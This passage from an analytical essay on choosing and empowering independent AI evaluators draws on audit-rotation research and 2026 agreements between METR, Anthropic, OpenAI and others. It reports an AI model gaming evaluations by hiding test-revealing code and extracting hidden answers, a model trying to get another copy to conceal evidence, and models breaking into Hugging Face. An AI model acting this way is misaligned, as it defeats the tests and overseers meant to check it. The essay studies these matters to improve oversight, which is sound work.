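Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, had much more data, obtained from the PCAOB, which inspects US audit firms. They followed 3,333 clients of six large firms from 2008 to 2014, covering 3,852 changes of partner. On average, they found no decline in audit quality over a partner's term and little benefit from a new partner. Their main tests could have detected yearly changes worth less than 0.1% of a client's assets, so the sample was large enough to show a meaningful effect. One measure favoured rotation. Companies announced more corrections of past accounts in the two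 years after a new partner arrived, which is consistent with new partners finding old mistakes. The published version, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, reached the same overall conclusion.

Limits on partners' terms may still be useful. Nearly every partner in the US data left within five years, so the study can't show what would have happened after ten. Gipper and colleagues suggest that five years may be short enough to prevent a serious decline, and that strict US oversight may also help.

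Audit firms also worked to make handovers between partners smooth. Audit hours rose in a new partner's first year while fees fell, so the firms bore much of the cost. At large clients, the incoming partner often shadowed the outgoing one before taking over. Changing the whole audit firm was more disruptive, and PCAOB inspectors were more likely to find faults in the first year afterwards. An AI evaluator could replace the person leading its work with a developer every two years or so, with a few months of overlap, while the rest of the team stayed. That would preserve more knowledge than replacing the evaluator, but it wouldn't make the evaluator less dependent on the developer's goodwill.

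A lead evaluator who is rotated off has to stay away long enough before returning. In China, audit partners may return to a client after two years. According to *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?*, partners were more likely to return if their replacement had made large corrections to the client's accounts shortly before they became eligible to come back. Those who returned then treated their old clients more favourably. An AI developer that disliked a strict new lead could press for the old one in the same way.

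### One model, three estimates

In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol whose result depended almost entirely on how the evaluators handled cheating. METR used a standard set of software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method the task forbade. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

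METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic software. It then calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

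The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in all three calculations. To see how this can happen, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% (three out of five) if the evaluator discards those runs. Only the first rate is below the 50% that defines the time horizon.

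Each way of handling runs in which the model cheats has a drawback. The model might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for something other than the skill being tested. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative, which is why the upper end of the middle estimate is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

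Evaluators also had to decide what to search for and which methods to forbid. METR thinks its prompts and exact task wording may have influenced how often the model cheated. A team that wrote clearer instructions might have seen less cheating, and a team that searched the records less carefully would have counted some of the cheating as success.

METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. It judged from these that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors in software and research, and therefore didn't believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. A lead who applied METR's standard method mechanically could have published the figure of 11.3 hours and left readers with a much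 more definite impression.

The report's view of the model's character involved even more judgement. METR had seen the model cheat and conceal misbehaviour, and OpenAI had told it about other incidents. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and disclosed these problems, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. A more sceptical lead could reply that catching clumsy misbehaviour is weak evidence that OpenAI would catch skilful misbehaviour. METR accepted part of this point. It would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI disclosed, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

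METR may have made these decisions collectively, and its standard methods limited what any one person could do. But two competent leads could have agreed on every recorded fact and still written reports with quite different messages.

### Drawing out a model's full ability

The GPT-5.6 Sol case shows how a careless evaluator could overestimate a model, but underestimating one may be easier. Elicitation means trying to draw out everything a model can do, by improving its instructions and tools, giving it more computing power and attempts, or sometimes training it further. OpenAI's examples of weak test software and small token budgets were failures of elicitation.

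A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the evaluator failed to bring it out. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and a new model could complete 60% under ideal conditions. A skilled team that draws out 95% of the model's ability would measure 57% and report that it is above the threshold. A weaker team that draws out 75% would measure 45% and could report that the model is below the threshold, even if the team was honest and every run was accurate.

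A developer that wants a reassuring report can therefore get one from an honest evaluator with poor elicitation skills. Rules about fees and shares wouldn't expose this choice, and the evaluator might not realise why the developer had picked it.

Access can make up for some lack of skill. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, access to the model's unedited reasoning, and a guide to setting up its coding software. Brundage and colleagues argue that evaluators need versions without safeguards to find out how dangerous a model could be at worst. But someone still has to notice when a model refuses a task it could do or a tool fails without an error message.

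An appointing body could test candidates' elicitation skill before hiring. It could give each candidate the same older model, whose best known scores are on record, and see how close they came to those scores, without counting cheating as success. This would favour people who had practised on that model, so the body would have to change models often. The test would still reveal more about a candidate's skill than a degree or a list of past clients.

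### Shares, certificates and job changes

Several proposed rules apply to leads personally. Each would make it harder to find a lead in a field that already has too few.

Many experts in frontier AI own shares in a developer. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit and require them to disclose indirect holdings. Other team members could keep their shares if they disclosed them. The AEF-1 standard is stricter and requires anyone who directly holds shares, or whose immediate family does, to step aside.

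The looser rule keeps more experts available, but a specialist who owns shares could still influence what the lead sees. The rule also covers only the company under audit, so a lead could own shares in a competitor that would gain from a harsh report. How much a strict rule shrinks the pool of experts depends partly on how easily people can sell their shares. Anthropic's former employees should find this easier now that its shares trade publicly, once any restrictions on early sales have ended.

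Kalkar and colleagues propose a "Certified Evaluation Professional" qualification, which could be modelled on an existing certificate in AI governance. They also suggest periodic renewal, as with a privacy certificate that people must renew every two years. Candidates would have to show that they can design an evaluation, apply its methods, interpret the results and recognise when the evidence doesn't support a conclusion. METR needed that last skill when its three estimates disagreed. An evaluation organisation would keep its official approval only if its staff had current certificates.

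Evidence from factories gives this idea some support, because specific training was associated with more recorded violations while general education wasn't. But nobody yet has the criteria or institutions to certify AI evaluators, and someone who applies a method correctly may still be using a bad method. Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluation could turn into routine checklists. An exam written in 2026 might not cover the ways models cheat in 2028, and studying for it would take experienced people away from evaluations. A practical test on recent models, repeated often, would probably be more useful than a long course.

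A lead who recently worked for a developer may defend former colleagues' decisions, and one who hopes to work there next may avoid offending it. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend waiting periods for moves in both directions. Where a long wait would exclude too many people, a recent employee could do a narrow technical job on the team but not lead it. The evaluator would have to justify and publicly disclose any such exception.

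Requiring staff to wait between leaving an evaluator and joining a developer could help evaluators keep their staff. In accounting, *Individual auditor turnover and audit quality* used the CVs of more than 106,000 auditors and found that offices with higher turnover had more clients that later corrected their accounts. The link was stronger when experienced people left and when the office was short of staff, as AI evaluators often are. But a strict waiting period could discourage people from joining an evaluator, because the big developers are among the main employers of people with these skills.

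Together the rules could leave very few candidates. Suppose 20 people could lead a certain kind of biological evaluation, but 40% of them own shares in the developer and a quarter of the rest left it too recently. The rules would leave nine candidates. If only a third of those are free when the work starts, the appointing body has three people to choose from, even before it considers their ability. Limiting the strictest rules to the lead, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, would at least let people who are barred from leading contribute.

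Publishing the lead's name would not exclude anyone. The PCAOB now requires US audit firms to name the partner in charge of each listed company's audit. According to Huang, it cited research by Gul and colleagues in support of the change and called a firm's reputation "an imprecise signal of audit quality". The Illinois law already requires a lead auditor to sign AI audits. If reports named the lead, an appointing body could see whether later evidence had contradicted that person's earlier conclusions.

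Naming leads would also help developers avoid strict ones, particularly where a developer has a say over individual team members, as OpenAI does. An appointing body should therefore ask why any lead leaves early. In US data on audit partners, Gipper and colleagues found that unexplained early departures tended to follow poor audits, which suggests that audit firms were removing weak partners. An AI evaluator might likewise remove a weak lead, but it might also remove a good one because the developer complained.

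## Whether access and publication terms matter more than the choice of evaluator

Even a strict and skilled lead evaluator can report only on what the developer lets the team see. Sometimes the developer must also approve the text, as OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. If developers keep these powers, it may hardly matter who chooses the evaluator, because a company could limit what even its harshest critic sees and publishes.

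DeAngelo's formula helps to show when this would be true. An evaluator detects a problem only if the material it receives contains some sign of the problem and it then spots that sign. Separating these steps gives:

Q = P(visible) × P(find given visible) × P(report given found)

Suppose the developer's terms leave half of all serious problems visible, and the evaluator finds 80% of those and reports 90% of what it finds. The share of serious problems that gets reported is then Q = 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.36. Finding every visible problem would raise Q to 0.45, while giving the same evaluator full access would raise it to 0.72. The result reverses if 90% of problems are visible but the evaluator finds only 40% of them. Q is then about 0.32, and full access would raise it to 0.36, while finding every visible problem would raise it to 0.81. Full access therefore helps more than perfect skill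 when the share of problems that are visible is smaller than the share of visible problems the evaluator finds.

METR's work in 2026 gives a rough idea of what the terms do, because the same organisation examined developers under very different ones.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, is the most generous so far. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable to the public but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Anthropic therefore shows this material to evaluators, who publish evidence and conclusions.

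Anthropic gives the six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk staff and encourages its other employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. METR may publicly describe the kind of information Anthropic removed and dispute the redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the information.

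Most evaluators get less than this. Reuters described three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

- **First tier.** The evaluator carries out a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.
- **Second tier.** The evaluator receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it may publicly challenge.
- **Third tier.** The evaluator has access close to an employee's, with publication rights similar to the second tier's.

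METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio is in the first, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after its current review. An evaluator that hopes to move to a higher tier has a reason to be agreeable. Anthropic's choice of tier may therefore affect a review as much as its choice of evaluator.

The terms may also depend on who the evaluator is. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks then said Anthropic had become more open. METR had just published a proposal asking developers to allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Nobody has shown that METR's demands changed Anthropic's mind, but an evaluator with $71 million in donor commitments could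 afford to refuse a bad agreement. A developer that chooses its evaluators can also look for one that asks for less.

Evaluators with more access also need more staff and skill. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that six people can't audit a frontier developer. They would receive as many documents as employees do, and could spend most of their time keeping up. Krell's firm sells security services, but Anthropic does have far more than six people producing those documents, which supports his point. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

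### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a different task.

Apollo Research is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether training encourages models to subvert the controls on them, whether tests can provoke this, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

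METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. METR can set its own priorities within that run. It had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". METR had also wanted to analyse internal incidents. A second, broader assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, will go ahead only if the two sides agree on its scope.

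Transluce, a non-profit research group, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve each member of the embedded team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

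Goodfire's analysis of models during training is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. He also relayed a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

The table compares these agreements with METR's work at Anthropic and an earlier inquiry at OpenAI. A dash means the cited accounts don't give that term.

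| Arrangement | Who pays | Who approves the team | Duration | Access to systems and staff | Who sets priorities | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, Hugging Face inquiry | METR takes no fee | — | Six days on site | Couldn't query the model involved or directly access infrastructure data | — | Team published its findings |
| METR at Anthropic, study of research pace | METR's donors; Anthropic supplied tokens | — | 11 weeks | Extensive internal data; about 15 interviews | — | Anthropic could redact anything non-public; METR could disclose that it had |
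| METR at Anthropic, embedded team | METR takes no fee | — | Ongoing | Close to a risk employee's; staff encouraged to talk | — | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may dispute |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | — | — | Four months | Selected models and records; approved staff | Four agreed questions | OpenAI may request redactions; limits on using staff statements |
| METR at OpenAI | METR takes no fee | — | — | Models and records from one training run | METR, within that run | — |
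| Transluce at OpenAI | No fee; OpenAI covers computing | OpenAI | Six weeks | A few models, selected tests and documents; approved staff | Agreed scope; OpenAI decides on extra access | Redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | — | — | — | Internal workings of models in training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Will publish some findings |

### Interviews and what evaluators may publish from them

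Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI often approves the members of these teams and can choose which employees they interview. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches the team but isn't on the approved list.

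An invented example shows how much the choice of interviewees could matter. Suppose 200 employees work on the systems under review, five of them know about a serious fault, and the evaluator can interview 15. If the evaluator picked the 15 at random, its chance of interviewing at least one of the five would be about 33%. If OpenAI picked the people who knew most about the system's weaknesses, the chance could approach 100%. If it picked those most likely to be reassuring, the chance could be close to zero. An outsider couldn't tell how OpenAI had made its choice.

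Even when an employee tells Apollo something, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction is defensible, because an employee may repeat a rumour or misunderstand another team's work. But an employee's account is most valuable when no document records the problem, which is also when Apollo would find it hardest to confirm the account independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo is allowed to say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but perhaps not whether it was serious.

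Transluce's agreement gives its team access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the team can't publish results about any such model. The models that broke into Hugging Face were internal, so the public might never learn of a discovery about a similar model. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would, because it is to receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. Delaware's list of the committee's powers doesn't include this kind of direct contact with an evaluator, though the agreement provides it only for this one pilot.

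These terms are still better than the ones OpenAI used a year earlier. In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. The contracts required written approval before any publication and made the outputs of unreleased models, and even the contract terms, confidential. An evaluator bound by such terms might have been unable to tell readers how little it had seen. Apollo and Transluce can now describe the limits on their work, which helps readers decide how much to trust a report that finds no problems.

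### OpenAI's reasons and its critics' replies

OpenAI's main defence is that embedded assessment is new and has no agreed standards. It told NPR, in a statement carried by Boise State Public Radio, that it expected to deepen these relationships over time and that evaluators could ask to interview people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI has also presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

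Giving outside evaluators access carries a real security risk. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its computer systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target.

Critics compare the agreements with Altman's promise in September to give evaluators access like an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce said its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz pointed out that none of the four evaluators would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

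Security justifies some of the restrictions better than others. OpenAI has good reason to vet people who will see its unreleased models. Once it has vetted them and has them working in its offices on its devices, choosing whom they interview adds much less protection. It also works against one of OpenAI's stated aims, letting evaluators "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", because OpenAI can't be sure that its list of interviewees includes the employee who has noticed such a failure.

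### The Hugging Face inquiry and three dismissals

OpenAI had shown a similar mixture of openness and control after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. It initially allowed two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. That gave them at most 18 person-days on site to reconstruct an incident that involved many agents and a vast number of records.

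The team could not query the model involved and had no direct access to infrastructure data. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three members, later wrote that the AI agents they had relied on for much of the analysis often produced work that was wrong, overconfident or missing important details. More time would have let people check more of that work, and better access would have let them test their explanations on the model itself. A different evaluator on the same terms would have faced both problems, so this is the clearest case in 2026 of terms limiting a capable team.

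The inquiry also covered only one incident. ITPro reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI could answer that many were minor. An outside evaluator with the right to choose which incidents to examine could help settle how serious they were, but METR's new agreement is limited to a single training run.

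OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the inquiry. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said it dismissed them for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. He doesn't take a position on whether the dismissals were justified.

All three have since criticised the November agreements, arguing that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he had watched outside evaluators negotiate over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the evaluators needed to negotiate at all when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. His account supports the claim that OpenAI retreated from its promise, but it doesn't settle whether the three broke its rules on sharing information.

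Even if the dismissals were fair, an employee who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs over contact with outsiders may give an evaluator only safe answers. OpenAI could reduce this risk by stating in writing what employees may tell evaluators and promising not to punish them for saying it.

Tightly limited access can still produce useful results. In October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring system, in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee found several new vulnerabilities. METR's test of Anthropic's monitors in March also took three weeks and needed only one person. Limits on access weaken reassuring conclusions the most, because an evaluator needs to find only one vulnerability to prove that a monitor has one, but has to look nearly everywhere to conclude that a company has no serious problem.

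### The redactions in METR's November report

On 5 November METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The study began before the embedded team's work and under different terms, so it doesn't show how the 15 October agreement works in practice. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is nearly 140 working days, more than seven times the on-site total for the Hugging Face inquiry. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that METR described its access to internal data as unprecedented.

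METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk.

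Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It said it wanted to remove details that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees its safety policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup could give competitors a roadmap and so increase the dangers that worried METR.

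This is a serious argument, because the report's subject was a trade secret with safety implications. It also gives Anthropic a reason to withhold whatever is most important. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions removed METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. Without that analysis, readers can't judge for themselves whether the speedup is likely to continue.

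Despite the redactions, METR published a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic while the company was preparing to list its shares. METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. Even a highly skilled evaluator couldn't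 have revealed this difference if it had seen only the public version.

But heavy redaction also makes the choice of evaluator more important. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to combine it. Another evaluator might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence, and nobody outside could have told which was better supported. When an evaluator can't publish its data, readers can't check its reasoning, so they have to rely on its judgement and honesty, and therefore on whoever chose it.

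For its earlier Frontier Risk Report, by contrast, METR stated that none of the four participating companies had redacted anything else important to its conclusions, except where it said otherwise. METR was the evaluator and Anthropic a participant in both cases, so the difference probably had more to do with the subject. The October agreement covers redactions more narrowly, and an account of what is slowing down research doesn't obviously fall within the categories reported so far. The embedded team's first report on a similar subject will test how narrow those categories are.

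### What embedded assessments need

In September 2026, before the METR and OpenAI agreements, Charnock and colleagues identified seven matters to settle for an embedded assessment to be credible: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they visit, the contract terms, what they publish, and who hears about unresolved problems.

They recommend that evaluators cover at least three areas: whether monitors catch harmful behaviour by the company's own AI agents and staff respond properly; whether agents can get around their restrictions; and whether models remain aligned throughout training and use. These areas are hard to examine from outside, and failures in them can affect people who have no dealings with the developer, as happened with Hugging Face.

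Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators should have the same access to systems, documents and people as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. If an evaluator asks for more, they say, the developer should provide it or give a specific reason for refusing. Under Transluce's agreement, by contrast, OpenAI decides on each request, and it is up to Transluce to appeal against a refusal or report it publicly.

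They accept that an evaluator on site may come across trade secrets by accident. Their remedies include supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take off site, and making them wait before joining a competitor. Working on site can improve security, because sensitive material never has to leave the building. None of these measures requires the developer to choose which employees evaluators may interview.

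They also want assessments to be continuous, because a finding about one model may be out of date a few months later, and they want targeted investigations after serious incidents. Evaluators should publish detailed reports at least every quarter and keep editorial control. The developer would see each report first and could redact sensitive details, but not unfavourable findings. The evaluator would tell readers when a redaction affected its conclusions.

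After an evaluator reports its findings, a named senior employee should be responsible for the company's response, and the company should publish which recommendations it will adopt. Unresolved concerns should go to the board or a similar body, and eventually to the government if the company fails to deal with them. Otherwise the evaluation could have no effect, even if the evaluator had excellent access and published everything it found.

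Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close to this standard on access and publication. OpenAI's agreements fall short on both, and its pilots have fixed terms or limited subjects. However, Transluce's right to approach the Safety and Security Committee follows the advice on unresolved concerns. The standard is informed advice, based on two short pilots and comparisons with industries such as banking and nuclear power. Nobody has yet tested it by comparing assessments that meet it with ones that don't.

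### Authority over design and infrastructure

Adan and colleagues offer broader evidence that choosing the tests isn't enough to make evaluators independent. In their twelve African projects, evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure, such as computing power and model access, had at most partial independence.

They began with more than 200 possible sources, assessed 47 and kept the 12 projects that met their criteria. Ten of these tested models or benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and the other two criticised existing evaluations or evidence. The projects fell into three groups:

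- **Extractive collaboration.** African participants supplied data, labour or some of the design, while outsiders controlled the infrastructure. They had little or no independence.
- **Dependent innovation.** African teams led the design but relied on infrastructure that they didn't control, or lacked it altogether.
- **Constrained independence.** African teams led the design and had at least some control over the infrastructure, but lacked the resources to expand or continue the work.

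To check whether poverty alone explained this pattern, Adan and colleagues also examined three joint testing exercises run by an international network of government AI institutes, most of whose ten members are from rich countries. They found a similar division of work. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, while others contributed tasks, translations or annotations. A fourth group, which appeared only in these exercises, ran tests that other people had designed. This group included the EU's AI Office.

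Kenya is the network's only African member. It moved from annotating data to designing tasks. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, its researchers wrote tests on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated material into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led that exercise, and no published record shows Kenya running a model. Kenyan staff received credit as co-authors, but co-authorship doesn't show they could have repeated the evaluation on their own.

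Adan and colleagues count the ability to run, repeat and continue tests as part of independence, so an evaluator without infrastructure is almost bound to score lower. This makes their finding about partial independence less surprising. Their study is more useful as a description of how often people who appear to be running an evaluation depend on someone else's permission.

Even well-funded evaluators can depend on AI companies for access. Adan and colleagues consider a philanthropic grant to belong to the evaluator, but credits from a technology company to be only partly under the evaluator's control, because the company can withdraw them. By that reasoning, METR controls its salaries but not its access to Claude or GPT models.

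This limits what changing who selects the evaluator could achieve alone. A board committee or public body could choose METR for a developer that would never have invited it, and METR could still spend its term negotiating for records. The appointing body would also need the power to grant access, like the power Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives the Commission. Even with that power, if it appointed an evaluator with too few skilled people, the evaluator might miss important information in the records.

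## What comparisons of AI evaluations show

The most direct test of whether the choice of evaluator matters would be to compare the findings of differently chosen evaluators who examined the same thing. A few comparisons are roughly of this kind, but in each one something else also differed, such as the model version, the date or the available evidence, so none isolates the effect of who chose the evaluator. They are better evidence of what evaluators miss and of what an invited evaluator is willing to publish.

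### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026, with Anthropic's cooperation and without payment.

The first review concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low but listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. An earlier draft of the review had listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and Anthropic dealt with many of them by revising its report.

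Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on its models' written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model punished for writing down thoughts about misbehaving may learn to hide the thoughts and keep the behaviour. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and changed parts of the report. METR also wanted to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published.

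In March 2026, METR published separate reviews of two successive versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and included an appendix on how the reviews differed (METR, 2026).

METR was much more critical in May. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model, which METR thought had too few respondents, answer options that were too coarse, and misleading framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on this evidence alone, but accepted it because of its own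 tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field.

The October 2026 review dealt with misalignment. Anthropic had claimed in its *Risk Report* (2026) that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment was "very unlikely". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that METR's own methods would have detected a higher risk.

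| Review | Subject | What METR saw | Was the risk low? | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal documents, answers from staff | Yes | Overconfident about detecting hidden misbehaviour |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 | Report and other private material | Yes, but because of other evidence | Report doesn't support its conclusion |
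| October 2026 | Misalignment | Anthropic's internal report only | Yes, as a best guess | Far from adequate for ruling out misalignment |
| November 2026 | Automated research by July's models | Private report and extensive internal data | Yes | Models may already have crossed a warning threshold |

These reviews are good evidence that an evaluator can publish serious criticism of a developer that invited it. Anthropic had the right to veto the October 2026 review or redact any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and left its conclusions unchanged.

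In every review in the table, METR faulted the reasoning but accepted the conclusion, a pattern critics could reasonably point to. The risk may really have been low, but an evaluator that wanted to stay on good terms with Anthropic might also find it easier to criticize an argument than to declare a model dangerous. Agreement doesn't distinguish these explanations very well. Suppose that, when the risk is low, a lenient evaluator would accept the developer's conclusion 95% of the time and a strict one 85% of the time. The probability of four agreements in a row would be 0.95⁴, or 81%, with the lenient evaluator and 0.85⁴, or 52%, with the strict one, so the record would be only about 1.6 times as likely with the lenient evaluator as with the strict one.

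A more useful comparison would be with an evaluator that someone else had chosen and that saw the same private evidence. No such evaluator has reviewed these reports, so we can't tell from METR's record what one would have found. An invited evaluator without METR's donor funding might also have been less frank.

### What METR left out

In its Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR described how its relationships with developers affected its work. It let each company withdraw without the public finding out, at any point before the company approved the use of its private information. It was also fairly slow to contest redactions. It made both decisions partly because it needed to stay on good terms with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little bearing on the main assessment, and it tried not to invite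 comparisons between the companies.

METR stood by its conclusions, and any careful evaluator would leave out a weak claim of little relevance. But an evaluator that did not need the companies' goodwill might have published more of the unflattering details and compared the four companies openly. Such comparisons would help customers and legislators, who may want to know which developer has the weakest monitoring. However, such an evaluator would probably have had no inside information to compare.

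METR has also evaluated models without an invitation. Of the 15 reports on models' abilities it lists since March 2023, it labels 12 as partnerships with developers and three as having no company involvement. Comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of an invitation, because all three uninvited evaluations were of Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen. Any difference in tone could reflect the models or METR's more limited access to them.

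### Anthropic's own second looks

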